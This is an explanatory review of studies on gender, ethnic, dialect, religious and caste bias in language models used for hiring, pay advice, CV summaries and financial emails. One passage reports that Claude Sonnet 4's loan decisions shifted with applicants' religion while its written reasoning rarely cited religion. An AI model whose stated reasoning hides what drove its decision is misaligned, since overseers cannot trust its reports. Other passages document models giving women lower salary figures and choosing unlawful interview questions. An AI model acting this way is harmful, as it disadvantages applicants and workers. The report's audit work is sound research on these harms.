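The distinction between explicit and implicit bias comes from psychology. According to *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), psychologists measure explicit bias by asking people about their attitudes, and implicit bias indirectly, with tests. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. In one round, one key might stand for both "Black" and "unpleasant", and in another for both "Black" and "pleasant". Participants are typically much faster in the first round, which suggests that they already link "Black" with "unpleasant".

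Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, adapted this test for language models. Their version records choices instead of reaction times:

1. The researchers choose a stereotype, such as the link between men and careers, and two names to represent the groups, such as John and Sara.
2. They write a list of words, some of which fit the stereotype of one group ("professional") and some the other ("baby", "kitchen").
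3. They ask the model to write one of the two names next to each word. The prompt doesn't mention gender.
4. They add the share of John's words that are stereotypically male to the share of Sara's that are stereotypically female, and subtract 1.

The score is 0 if the model assigns the names without regard to the stereotype, 1 if it follows the stereotype every time and −1 if it always reverses it. Suppose a list has eight words about work and eight about home. If the model gives John seven work words and one home word, and gives Sara the rest, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1, or 0.75.

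Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4. *Could you be wrong* (2025) summarises their finding that most models which passed explicit tests still produced racist and sexist associations. The models also showed stereotyped preferences when they had to choose between two candidates.

The word test has the same weakness as other forced choices, because the model must assign every word to somebody and a slight leaning can decide them all. Knowing a stereotype is also different from acting on it, and a sociologist could fill in the list just as a sexist would. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long disputed what the original test captures even in people, and reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces some of these biases but not others. Tests of pay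 and written assessments are better evidence of harm, because nobody loses money when a model writes "kitchen" next to Sara.

### Pay estimates for the same CV

The largest test of pay estimates, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026), used 2,484 anonymised CVs from a public dataset covering 24 fields of work. Each CV had twelve versions, for a man and a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. Work history, education and skills were the same in all twelve. The Arab versions mentioned a cultural society and the Arabic language, so they signalled ethnicity but not faith.

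The men's and women's versions differed in their top line and their descriptive words. The top line gave a name, an honorific and pronouns, such as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" or "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)". Men's versions used descriptive words such as "decisive" and "analytical", while women's used words such as "empathetic" and "caring". Each version also named a leadership role, which the researchers drew at random from a list for that gender.

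Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and once as a senior human resources expert with fairness training. The paper calls each of the ten combinations of model and role a panel. In all ten, the average estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the men's versions than for the women's. The table gives these gaps and those from a second instruction, which told the model to use only the name, although the prompt still contained the whole CV.

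| Model | Recruiter, whole CV | Senior expert, whole CV | Recruiter, "name only" | Senior expert, "name only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) | $2,297 (2.9%) | $2,119 (2.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) | $1,774 (2.2%) | $1,523 (1.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) | $3,486 (4.5%) | $2,597 (3.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) | $1,009 (1.3%) | $1,856 (2.3%) |
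| Mistral 7B | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) | $4,846 (4.3%) | $4,339 (3.9%) |

The gap favoured men within every ethnic group, and it remained under 48 different ways of cleaning and averaging the data. Telling the model to act as a fairness-trained expert had little effect. With the whole CV in the prompt, it significantly changed only GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, narrowing it by $321. The "name only" gaps are harder to interpret, because asking for a pay estimate based on a name practically invites stereotyping.

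Ethnic differences were much less consistent. With the ordinary recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5-turbo and none were for Llama. Asian versions ranked highest on average, and white and Native American versions lowest. These differences may not reflect ethnicity alone, because each group's CVs listed different activities. When the researchers asked four of the models to identify each applicant's group, the answer was "white" for only 8% of the white versions.

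The pay gap between men's and women's versions doesn't measure the effect of gender alone either, because the descriptive words changed along with the name. To separate the effects of the name and the words, Keita and colleagues ran a second experiment on 300 of the CVs, putting a man's name line above the "female" words and a woman's above the "male" ones. The table shows how much each part raised the estimate when the other stayed the same. Brackets mark effects that were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5-turbo is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

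| Model | Recruiter: man's name line | Recruiter: "male" words | Senior expert: man's name line | Senior expert: "male" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.4%) | +1.0% | (−0.2%) | +1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.5% | +1.0% | (+0.5%) | +1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3% | +2.3% | +2.0% | +1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | +1.2% | +2.5% | (+0.5%) | +2.9% |

The descriptive words made a difference in all eight cases, and the name, honorific and pronouns did in four. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptive words seem to account for the whole gap.

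Some of the effect of the wording may not be bias, because the roles differed in seniority. The men's list of leadership roles included "board committee chair" and "senior manager", while the women's included "team lead" and "people manager", and a board chair normally earns more than a team lead. When both versions had the same role, "business leader", the men's average was still higher in all ten panels, but the difference was significant in only six. The name line is therefore clearer evidence of unequal treatment, and it added 1.2% to 2.0% where it had a detectable effect.

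All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages may not apply to the models employers use now. Still, one model can favour different groups in different tasks. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B advanced women slightly more often than men, yet here it estimated lower pay for a woman's name. If an employer used the estimates to set offers, women would start on lower pay. The gap would also be easy to overlook because, as Keita and colleagues point out, EU pay transparency rules require a joint pay assessment only when an unexplained gap reaches 5%.

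### Advice on what to ask for

Applicants also use models to decide what salary to request, and a suggestion that is too low can cost them money.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave three tasks to four models from 2024 or early 2025 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B) to find out where bias would appear. In the first task, they told each model that it was, for example, a woman or a Hispanic person, then had it answer multiple-choice exam questions. Only two of 720 comparisons between groups were significant after correction for the number of tests.

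In the second task, a user who stated their sex asked whether their answer to an exam question was right. Where there was a significant difference, the model approved women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. This can disadvantage women, because a professional who asks a model to check her work is worse off if it approves her mistakes.

In the third task, the user stated a sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior post in Denver, in one of five fields. The researchers asked each question 30 times and compared the groups in pairs. They found statistically significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. Where the salaries differed, the models often suggested less to women than to men, and mostly less to refugees than to expatriates.

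Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the traits with the highest average pay suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because the traits were chosen for their extreme averages, this result mainly confirms that their separate effects add up. Few users would describe themselves this way when asking about pay, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may already have the information.

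Born and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with subtler cues. They sent 80,000 requests, divided equally between Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended significantly higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The gap varies so much between models that an average for "AI" is fairly meaningless, and Born and colleagues put more weight on its direction than on its size.

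This finding contrasts with the callback audits, in which recent models mostly treated men and women alike. The type of question is a likely reason, since a suggested salary has no obviously correct value and can reveal a bias too weak to change a yes-or-no answer. Developers may also have tested models' hiring decisions more thoroughly than their advice, though Born and colleagues' experiment can't show where in training the difference arose.

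The models also gave men and women different advice about what else to negotiate. Each model ranked 25 terms of employment by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the odds ratio for parental leave was similar. The models were more likely to rank company shares and help with relocation near the top for men. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. None of the prompts mentioned children or family.

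Perhaps the models are only predicting what users want. Women may on average value flexible hours more than men do, and putting those hours first would then save many women time. Born and colleagues reply that applying an average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even when the average is right. They also cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms differed less once the long-term cost in pay was clear. Predicting preferences also doesn't justify the lower salary targets, because it is hard to think of a preference that would make a woman want a lower salary for the same job.

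The harm depends on whether people follow the advice, which neither study tested. A user who checks the figure against published salaries may lose nothing. Born and colleagues used only names typical of white Americans, so their results don't show whether the gap is wider for Black or Hispanic women.

### What a 2% lower starting salary costs

Even a 2% gap in starting pay can add up, because later rises usually build on the starting salary. Suppose one new employee starts on $80,000 and another, who followed a model's lower suggestion, starts on $78,400. Both receive a 3% rise every year.

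| | Higher start | Lower start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $80,000 | $78,400 | $1,600 |
| Year 5 | $90,041 | $88,240 | $1,801 |
| Year 10 | $104,382 | $102,294 | $2,088 |
| Ten-year total | $917,110 | $898,768 | $18,342 |

The gap stays at 2%, but it grows in dollars because the salaries do. Over ten years it adds up to about $18,300, nearly a quarter of the first year's salary. To catch up in the second year, the lower-paid employee would need a 5.1% rise if her colleague got 3%.

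The example assumes that the employer pays exactly what the model suggests and that neither employee changes jobs or renegotiates. It also leaves out pension contributions and bonuses, which often depend on salary and would make the loss larger.

### References, summaries and assumed experience

Researchers who study references distinguish communal words, which describe warmth and care for others, from agentic words, which describe drive and leadership. Human referees tend to use more communal words for women and more agentic ones for men. In their 2023 paper "Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model", Yixin Wan and colleagues found the same tendency in reference letters written by two early chat models, ChatGPT and Alpaca. The harm is a weaker description, since a letter about a candidate's kindness will not help her much if a promotion panel wants a leader.

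Keita and colleagues looked for this pattern in the short recommendations that their five models wrote. The share of warm adjectives was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher in the women's versions, and the share of agentic ones was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher in the men's. Most of this difference arose because the CVs already described the women as "caring" and the men as "decisive", and the models reused those words. When the researchers removed the words added to the CVs from both recommendations, the differences shrank sharply, though small ones remained for some models. When they changed only the name, honorific and pronouns, just one of 16 comparisons of warm and agentic words showed a significant difference, and it went against the stereotype.

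The two results are compatible. A model summarising a full CV can take its adjectives from the CV, while a model asked to write a letter from little more than a name has to invent some. In the first case, the model can still do damage by passing on a human bias. If a manager's notes call a woman "supportive" and a man with the same results "driven", the appraisals that a model writes from those notes will probably preserve the difference.

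Ethnicity seems to matter more than gender when models summarise CVs. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise the same CVs with names and activities that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They compared the summaries on five automatic measures, such as reading ease and how positive the tone was, after checking with human resources staff that these measures reflected differences a recruiter would care about. Changing gender had almost no effect, but changing race made a significant difference in up to about 20% of the statistical tests. This share, which is not the proportion of people affected, was highest for Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model.

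Averages can also hide occasional large differences. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined 57,808 groups of summaries in which only the name varied. They found that unstable wording was concentrated in certain job families, and linked differences in how favourably a summary framed an applicant to later disagreement in hiring scores. A recruiter who reads only the summary could not detect these differences.

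Models can also guess the details of a person's career wrongly. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan found that women looked younger than men in the same occupations across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. When the researchers had ChatGPT write CVs, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it rated CVs, it gave older men higher scores.

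The harm in this case is that the worker is presumed to be less competent. A woman with twenty years' experience who asks a model to draft her profile might get one that suits a more junior person, and she may not spot every understatement. The risk is probably smaller when she supplies her job titles and employment dates, because the model has less to make up.

Models also associate ethnic groups with particular jobs. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared official statistics with thousands of fictional workers in each of 41 American occupations, generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Nearly all the generated housekeepers were Hispanic. The share of Black workers was on average 9 percentage points lower than in reality, and they were nearly absent from many occupations outside a few such as security guard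 and bus driver. The share of White workers was 31 points lower, so the models had not simply reproduced the real workforce or underrepresented every minority. Companies use such personas in design and marketing, where the immediate harm is to a group's image and any effect on real workers' careers is indirect.

### Dialect

A person's dialect can reveal ethnicity or class even in a document with no name on it. The main early study of how models respond to dialect, by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They borrowed the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers without knowing that the study is about dialect. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American Language (which they call African American English) and one in Standard American English. They asked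 the models what the writer was like, which job the writer might have, and how a court should treat the writer.

The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the texts in African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. They were also more likely to convict the writers of those texts, and to sentence them to death in a hypothetical murder case. When asked openly about African Americans, the models answered much more favourably. Training on human preferences had improved what they said about African Americans but had not removed their prejudice against the dialect.

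These models are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, and two small open models. It used 15 pairs of sentences, such as "I'm trying to save money and get my life together" and "I'm tryna stack some money and get my life right". The table shows how many of the 15 writers received each judgement, first for the standard version and then for the African American one.

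| Judgement of the writer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent" | 14 → 7 | 14 → 6 | 15 → 14 |
| "Lazy" | 3 → 10 | 10 → 14 | 3 → 8 |
| Software engineer, not janitor | 7 → 1 | 14 → 12 | 13 → 13 |
| Trusted with an important task | 4 → 3 | 11 → 7 | 8 → 4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" for 14 of the 15 texts in African American English. It also guessed names such as Jamal and Tyrone for the writers of these texts but not for the others, so it was associating the dialect with race. In Gao and colleagues' callback audit, the same model had slightly favoured applicants with Black names.

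The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. Even the fall from seven software engineers to one is barely significant. If no writer moved the other way, McNemar's statistic is 4.2, just above the threshold of 3.84. Some pairs hardly differ in dialect ("coming" and "comin"), while others also differ in formality, as when "exhausted" becomes "tired as hell". The sentences contain no information about qualifications, so a model made to choose between two jobs has to guess. Declining to choose would be more sensible, but software that requires an answer would still get one.

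Few people write a CV in dialect, so the danger is greater in chat messages, transcripts of spoken interviews or emails that a model summarises for a manager. The harm is again that the model rates the speaker as less competent, and applicants can't easily avoid this without changing how they speak.

### Interview answers from India and Britain

Something similar may happen to people who speak a different national variety of English. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded job seekers in India and Britain answering general interview questions on video. They transcribed the answers, replaced identifying details such as names and cities with placeholders, and had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, score 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts from 1 to 5.

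Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower than the British ones on hireability, overall impression and storytelling. Median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British ones. Style could explain some of the gap, since transcripts with long sentences or very simple language tended to score lower. But after the researchers adjusted for sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and how often people hedged or sounded certain, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

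The researchers then added names to 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest the applicant's gender, region (northern or southern) and caste (upper or lower). GPT-4o's scores didn't change with region or caste, and a slight effect of gender disappeared in closer comparisons. A name-swapping audit would therefore have missed that the model scored one country's applicants well below another's.

It is less certain whether the lower scores were unfair. The Indians were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and so may have had more work experience to talk about. Everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language. Speech recognition software also tends to make more mistakes with Indian accents, so the transcripts may have made some Indian speakers look less fluent than they were. No human recruiters scored the same answers for comparison. If the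 gap does come from the models, Indian applicants would lose interviews with international employers, even if their names were removed.

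## Bias by faith

Most audits change an applicant's name to suggest their group, but names suggest faith less reliably than gender or ethnicity. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether current models treat job applicants differently because of their religion. Researchers know more about the stereotypes that models repeat and the religious language they produce.

### Why faith is harder to test

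A name often suggests both ethnicity and religion. If a model scores Mohammed Khan's CV below John Smith's, the lower score may reflect bias against South Asians, Muslims or both. To separate the two, a researcher has to hold one constant, for instance by comparing two applicants with the same Pakistani surname, one of whom volunteers at a mosque and the other at a church.

Models can also infer religion from names in unexpected ways. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to write profiles of invented people, including their religion. The models mostly answered "Christian" or "unaffiliated". But when GPT-4o-mini was given only a name, it made 80% of the people with white-sounding names Jewish and 46% of those with Black-sounding names Muslim. The real American shares are about 3% and 2%. Each ethnic group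 had only 50 profiles, so the choice of names may have strongly affected the results, and the answers changed significantly when the prompt stated the person's ethnicity.

An audit that replaces Emily with Lakisha may therefore change the religion a model infers as well as the ethnicity, and either change could cause a gap in scores between the two names. The profiles don't show whether a model uses these inferences when it scores a CV.

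Many believers' CVs show no sign of their faith. An applicant named John Smith could be a Catholic, a Jehovah's Witness, a convert to Islam or an atheist, and applicants can leave out any membership that would reveal their faith. It may become visible only later, through dress, diet or a request for leave on a holy day. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites research in which headscarves changed the personality scores that software gave people on video. No test of CVs could detect this effect.

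### From GPT-3 to current models

The best-known finding on religion concerns GPT-3, which was a base model. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave it the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of its continuations were violent. With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", about 15% were. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time. Putting a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the opening words reduced the share of violent continuations, to 20% with the six most effective adjectives.

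Abid and colleagues identified violence by searching for keywords such as "shot", so a joke about shots of vodka could count as violent. But they used the same keywords for every religion, so false matches are unlikely to explain why the rate for Muslims was more than four times the rate for Christians.

Post-training weakened the association between Muslims and violence, though not steadily. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (Hemmatian and Varshney, 2022) tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. InstructGPT wrote few violent continuations when the prompt named a religion, but more when it used common Muslim names. The names of Muslim celebrities from non-violent fields led to relatively few, which suggests that details about an individual, of which a CV has many, can displace the stereotype.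 *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that ChatGPT was much more biased than InstructGPT when the prompt named a religion, but less biased than GPT-3.

Newer models have different leanings. For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), Israelsen, Carty and colleagues told 20 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious and non-religious identities, and another model rated how encouraging each answer was. On average, the models encouraged people more to become Catholics, Bahá'ís or Sikhs than to leave those groups. The balance was least favourable for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses, whereas a reader who knew only the GPT-3 result would probably have expected it to be least favourable for Muslims.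 Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, since religions differ in what they require of members and in whether they accept converts.

### Hiring decisions and declared faith

None of these experiments involved a job application. No one seems to have published results from an audit that gives current models the same CV with the applicant declared as Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Christian or non-religious. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) describe a suitable test in *MIRAGE*. A model scores a CV from 1 to 5, and only the phrase identifying the applicant as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular changes. However, they label their numerical results as placeholders, so the paper has no findings. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt in which an applicant, whose faith is varied, asks for help with an email to a hiring manager. This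 tests the help a model gives rather than whom it selects.

The closest usable result concerns loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate details that might affect a decision, then added each one to, or removed it from, otherwise identical applications. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, looking for effects absent from the models' written reasoning.

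In a test of 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time, so a bank that checked the reasoning would have missed the effect in most cases. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The paper that reported this test gives no size or direction for religion's effect on the other six models, because their reasoning mentioned religion too often for the effect to count as hidden.

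The hiring results include no effect of religion for any model. This isn't evidence of equal treatment, because religion may not have been among the details that a model generated for testing on that task.

Stereotype tests cannot show whether a model treats applicants of different faiths equally, because it may repeat a stereotype and still treat them equally, or avoid the stereotype and treat them unequally. The direction of bias is also hard to predict, as the loan result favoured minority religions.

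The evidence on human employers is much clearer. Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort (2010) applied for jobs in France as Marie Diouf and Khadija Diouf, two women with the same Senegalese surname and equivalent qualifications. Marie's CV mentioned Catholic organisations and Khadija's mentioned Muslim ones. Marie received callbacks from 21% of employers and Khadija from 8%, an impact ratio of 0.38. Ethnicity can't easily explain the difference because the surname was the same, although Marie is a common French name and may have suggested a more assimilated family. Researchers could quickly run the same test on a language model.

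### Religious language in financial advice

Models can also affect professionals who use them to write to clients. For *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), Khan, Umer and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in mid-2025 to write a short email in which a financial adviser recommends global stocks, a house or life insurance to a client. The prompt described each person as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or left their religion unstated, which made 16 pairings of adviser and client. Three researchers each ran every prompt once on each model, producing 432 emails, and recorded any religious language.

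Between 12% and 18% of the emails, depending on the model and the type of advice, contained none. Explicit religious terms, such as "halal", "dharma" or a quotation from scripture, appeared in 73% of ChatGPT's emails, 83% of Gemini's and 72% of Grok's. The difference between Gemini and Grok was statistically significant in only two of the study's six main analyses.

When the prompt gave neither person a religion, the emails never contained religious language. The 12% to 18% of emails without religious language include these control emails. Among the other emails, only about one in ten had no religious language.

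Some of this may be a reasonable response to the prompt. If the only detail a user gives about a client is that they are Hindu, a model might infer that the user wants the email to reflect the client's religion. This explanation is weaker when the prompt states only the adviser's religion. In 21 of 27 combinations of model, product and adviser's faith, the email drew on the adviser's religion when the client's was unstated. A client who never mentioned a faith might receive an appeal to Islamic duty because the adviser is Muslim.

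A client may find the email presumptuous or doubt the adviser's neutrality. This could happen without the adviser deliberately mentioning religion if the software adds a stored user profile to each prompt. Advisers can reduce the risk by leaving their own religion out of the prompt and checking the draft before sending it. Khan and colleagues recommend neutral wording unless the client asks for something else. Some clients will want their faith reflected in the substance of the advice as well as its tone. For example, a client who wants to follow Islamic law on interest needs a suitable product.

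The study measured only wording, not the quality of the recommendations or how clients felt about the emails. The models it tested are now more than a year old.

Models can also mention religion too little. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) checked whether answers to everyday ethical questions mentioned religion at all, counting even a passing reference to prayer or meditation. Across 27 models and 150 questions on matters such as grief and honesty, the models brought up religion less often than people expected, according to a summary in *JaleesBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI assistants as spiritual companions. This is compatible with the opposite problem, since models may say little about faith until a prompt mentions it and then say too much.

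### Caste

Caste is a hereditary social rank in South Asian societies. It is closely associated with Hinduism but distinct from religion, and Muslim, Christian and Sikh communities in the region also have caste divisions. A Brahmin, from a high-ranking caste, and a Dalit, from a group historically treated as "untouchable", may both be Hindu, so a test that compares Hindus with Muslims would miss caste bias.

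In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington had eight models write 1,920 conversations between colleagues about hiring a software developer, doctor, nurse or teacher. Each conversation concerned either race (Black and white) or caste (Brahmin and Dalit). The researchers labelled 100 of them for seven kinds of subtle harm, such as casting doubt on a group's competence, and trained another model on those labels to check the rest. This model detected harmful content in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of all conversations.

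The six open models did much worse than the two ChatGPT models. One of the ChatGPT models produced no harmful content about race but significantly more about caste, which fits the researchers' concern that safeguards designed in Western countries overlook caste. The prompts themselves brought up race or caste and left the models to continue the conversation, so the percentages measure how models portray Dalits and do not show how they would score a Dalit applicant.

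Studies of caste bias in CV screening have given mixed results. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, cite a 2025 study in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often. In their own test, four current open models scored CVs with 80 different Indian names on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, disadvantaged groups that India's constitution protects. Roy and colleagues found no significant link between the type of surname and an applicant's score or chance of being shortlisted.

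Individual scores still differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's CV 30 under the name Rahul Damor, which has a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari, which does not. Another model scored a lawyer's CV 23 points higher with a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname than without one. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and thousands of scores will include some large gaps by chance. The examples are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias, although an erratic score can still prevent a surgeon from getting an interview.

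### Mosque fundraising and charity fundraising

Suppose two applicants have identical CVs, except that one lists raising £40,000 for a mosque and the other lists raising the same amount for a national children's charity. If a model scores the first applicant lower, is that religious bias?

The comparison can't isolate the effect of religion, because a mosque also differs from a national charity in size and purpose. Two more versions of the CV would help, one with a church and one with a village hall. The table gives invented average scores out of 10 for three models, each with a different scoring pattern.

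| Campaign on the CV | Penalises Islam | Penalises any religion | Prefers national charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Church | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Village hall | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| National charity | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

An audit that compared only the mosque and the national charity would find the same one-point gap in all three models. The model that penalises Islam and the one that penalises any religion are both biased by faith, whatever the job. A model that scored the mosque fundraiser higher than the church fundraiser to "add diversity" would also be treating them unequally.

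A preference for experience at national charities may be relevant to some jobs, but not to bookkeeping. A national charity hiring a head of fundraising might reasonably value experience with corporate donors or televised appeals, but the model should then look for that specific experience and give a mosque fundraiser who has it the same credit. Even if the preference applies to everyone, it could disadvantage a religious minority whose members mostly volunteer through their places of worship.

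The mosque campaign could be more relevant for some jobs. A Muslim aid organisation may need someone who understands zakat, the annual payment to charity that Islam requires of Muslims who can afford it. The qualification is this knowledge, which a Christian who has run a zakat appeal would also have, and fundraising for a mosque doesn't prove that an applicant is Muslim.

Equal scores don't rule out bias elsewhere in the model's response. If its summary describes one applicant as "a successful fundraiser" and the other as "active in the Muslim community", the second applicant gets no credit for raising the £40,000. If the model recommends checking where the money came from, it should do so for both applicants.

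The model might also suggest asking only the mosque fundraiser about religious holidays. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models each choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. The list included 50 that the researchers classed as unlawful under American law, 11 of them about religion. When the prompt described only the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. When it added a memo citing company policy or an insurer's demands, the share exceeded 40% for the worst models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Newer models generally did better. With the insurer's memo, the share was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4.

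Questions about religious holidays were among the unlawful questions models chose most often, perhaps because they sound like questions about scheduling. An employer that needs someone on Saturdays can instead ask both applicants whether they can work the advertised hours.

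## How practitioners perceive the risk

Practitioners are people who use, buy, build or oversee language models at work. Most have probably never seen an audit of the tools they work with. They judge a model's bias from their own use, colleagues' stories and the news. Their judgement affects which tools an employer buys and how carefully anyone checks the output.

### Fears, experiences and test results

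A perceived risk is a harm that someone thinks a model might cause. A reported harm is one that someone says has already happened to them or someone they know. A measured disparity is a difference between groups that a test has found. Any of these can occur without the others. A Black accountant may fear that a bank's software will mark him down for his name, although it scores his CV the same under any name. A woman may blame software for a rejection that came from a human recruiter. A model may suggest lower pay to women than to men without anyone complaining, because each user sees only the answer to her own question.

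Small disparities are almost impossible to notice from experience. Suppose that every employer in a field uses a model that advances 26% of men's applications and 24% of women's. A woman who applies for 50 jobs can expect 12 interviews, and an equally qualified man can expect 13. Luck typically moves either total by about three, so neither could detect the bias, though an audit with 10,000 pairs of CVs would find it easily.

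Israelsen and colleagues, who studied models' advice on religious conversion, note that subtle bias can also lead people to blame their own shortcomings for unfair treatment. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how much bias exists.

### How common the worry is

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the broadest source, though it covers the general public and all kinds of AI. The survey reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The table shows six of the 13 bad outcomes included in the survey. The first column of figures gives the share of people who were at least moderately concerned about each outcome, and the second gives the share who said they had experienced or observed it.

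| Outcome | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity problems | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human interaction | 83% | 55% |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
| Inaccurate results | 77% | 54% |
| Environmental impact | 69% | 34% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

Bias ranked last of the 13 risks on both measures, although two-thirds of people were concerned about it. The researchers suggest some people may not know that AI can reproduce biases in its data. More people (54%) said they had experienced or observed AI making things fairer, for example by reducing human bias. That share was 66% in emerging economies and 43% in advanced ones.

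These figures record impressions, which nobody checked against the actual decisions. "Observed" may include something a person only read about. The category also doesn't specify who was disadvantaged, so it groups men who think software favours women with women who think it favours men.

Finance staff seem more worried when they imagine themselves as applicants. AB magazine's *AI fears are growing* reports that 45% of finance and accountancy professionals worldwide, and 69% in Britain (72% of women and 62% of men), were worried about AI in recruitment. The biggest concerns included algorithmic bias and a sense of distance and anonymity.

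Lawyers' main concern about AI is often accuracy. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), a survey of over 1,000 legal professionals, 39% named inaccurate or fabricated output as their biggest concern. LexisNexis sells legal AI, so it has an interest in the subject. Some lawyers' opinions may be based on little experience of AI. Only 37% of the 1,887 lawyers surveyed in the Australian state of Victoria for the Legal Services Research Centre's *Generative AI Use in the Legal Profession* (2026) reported using it.

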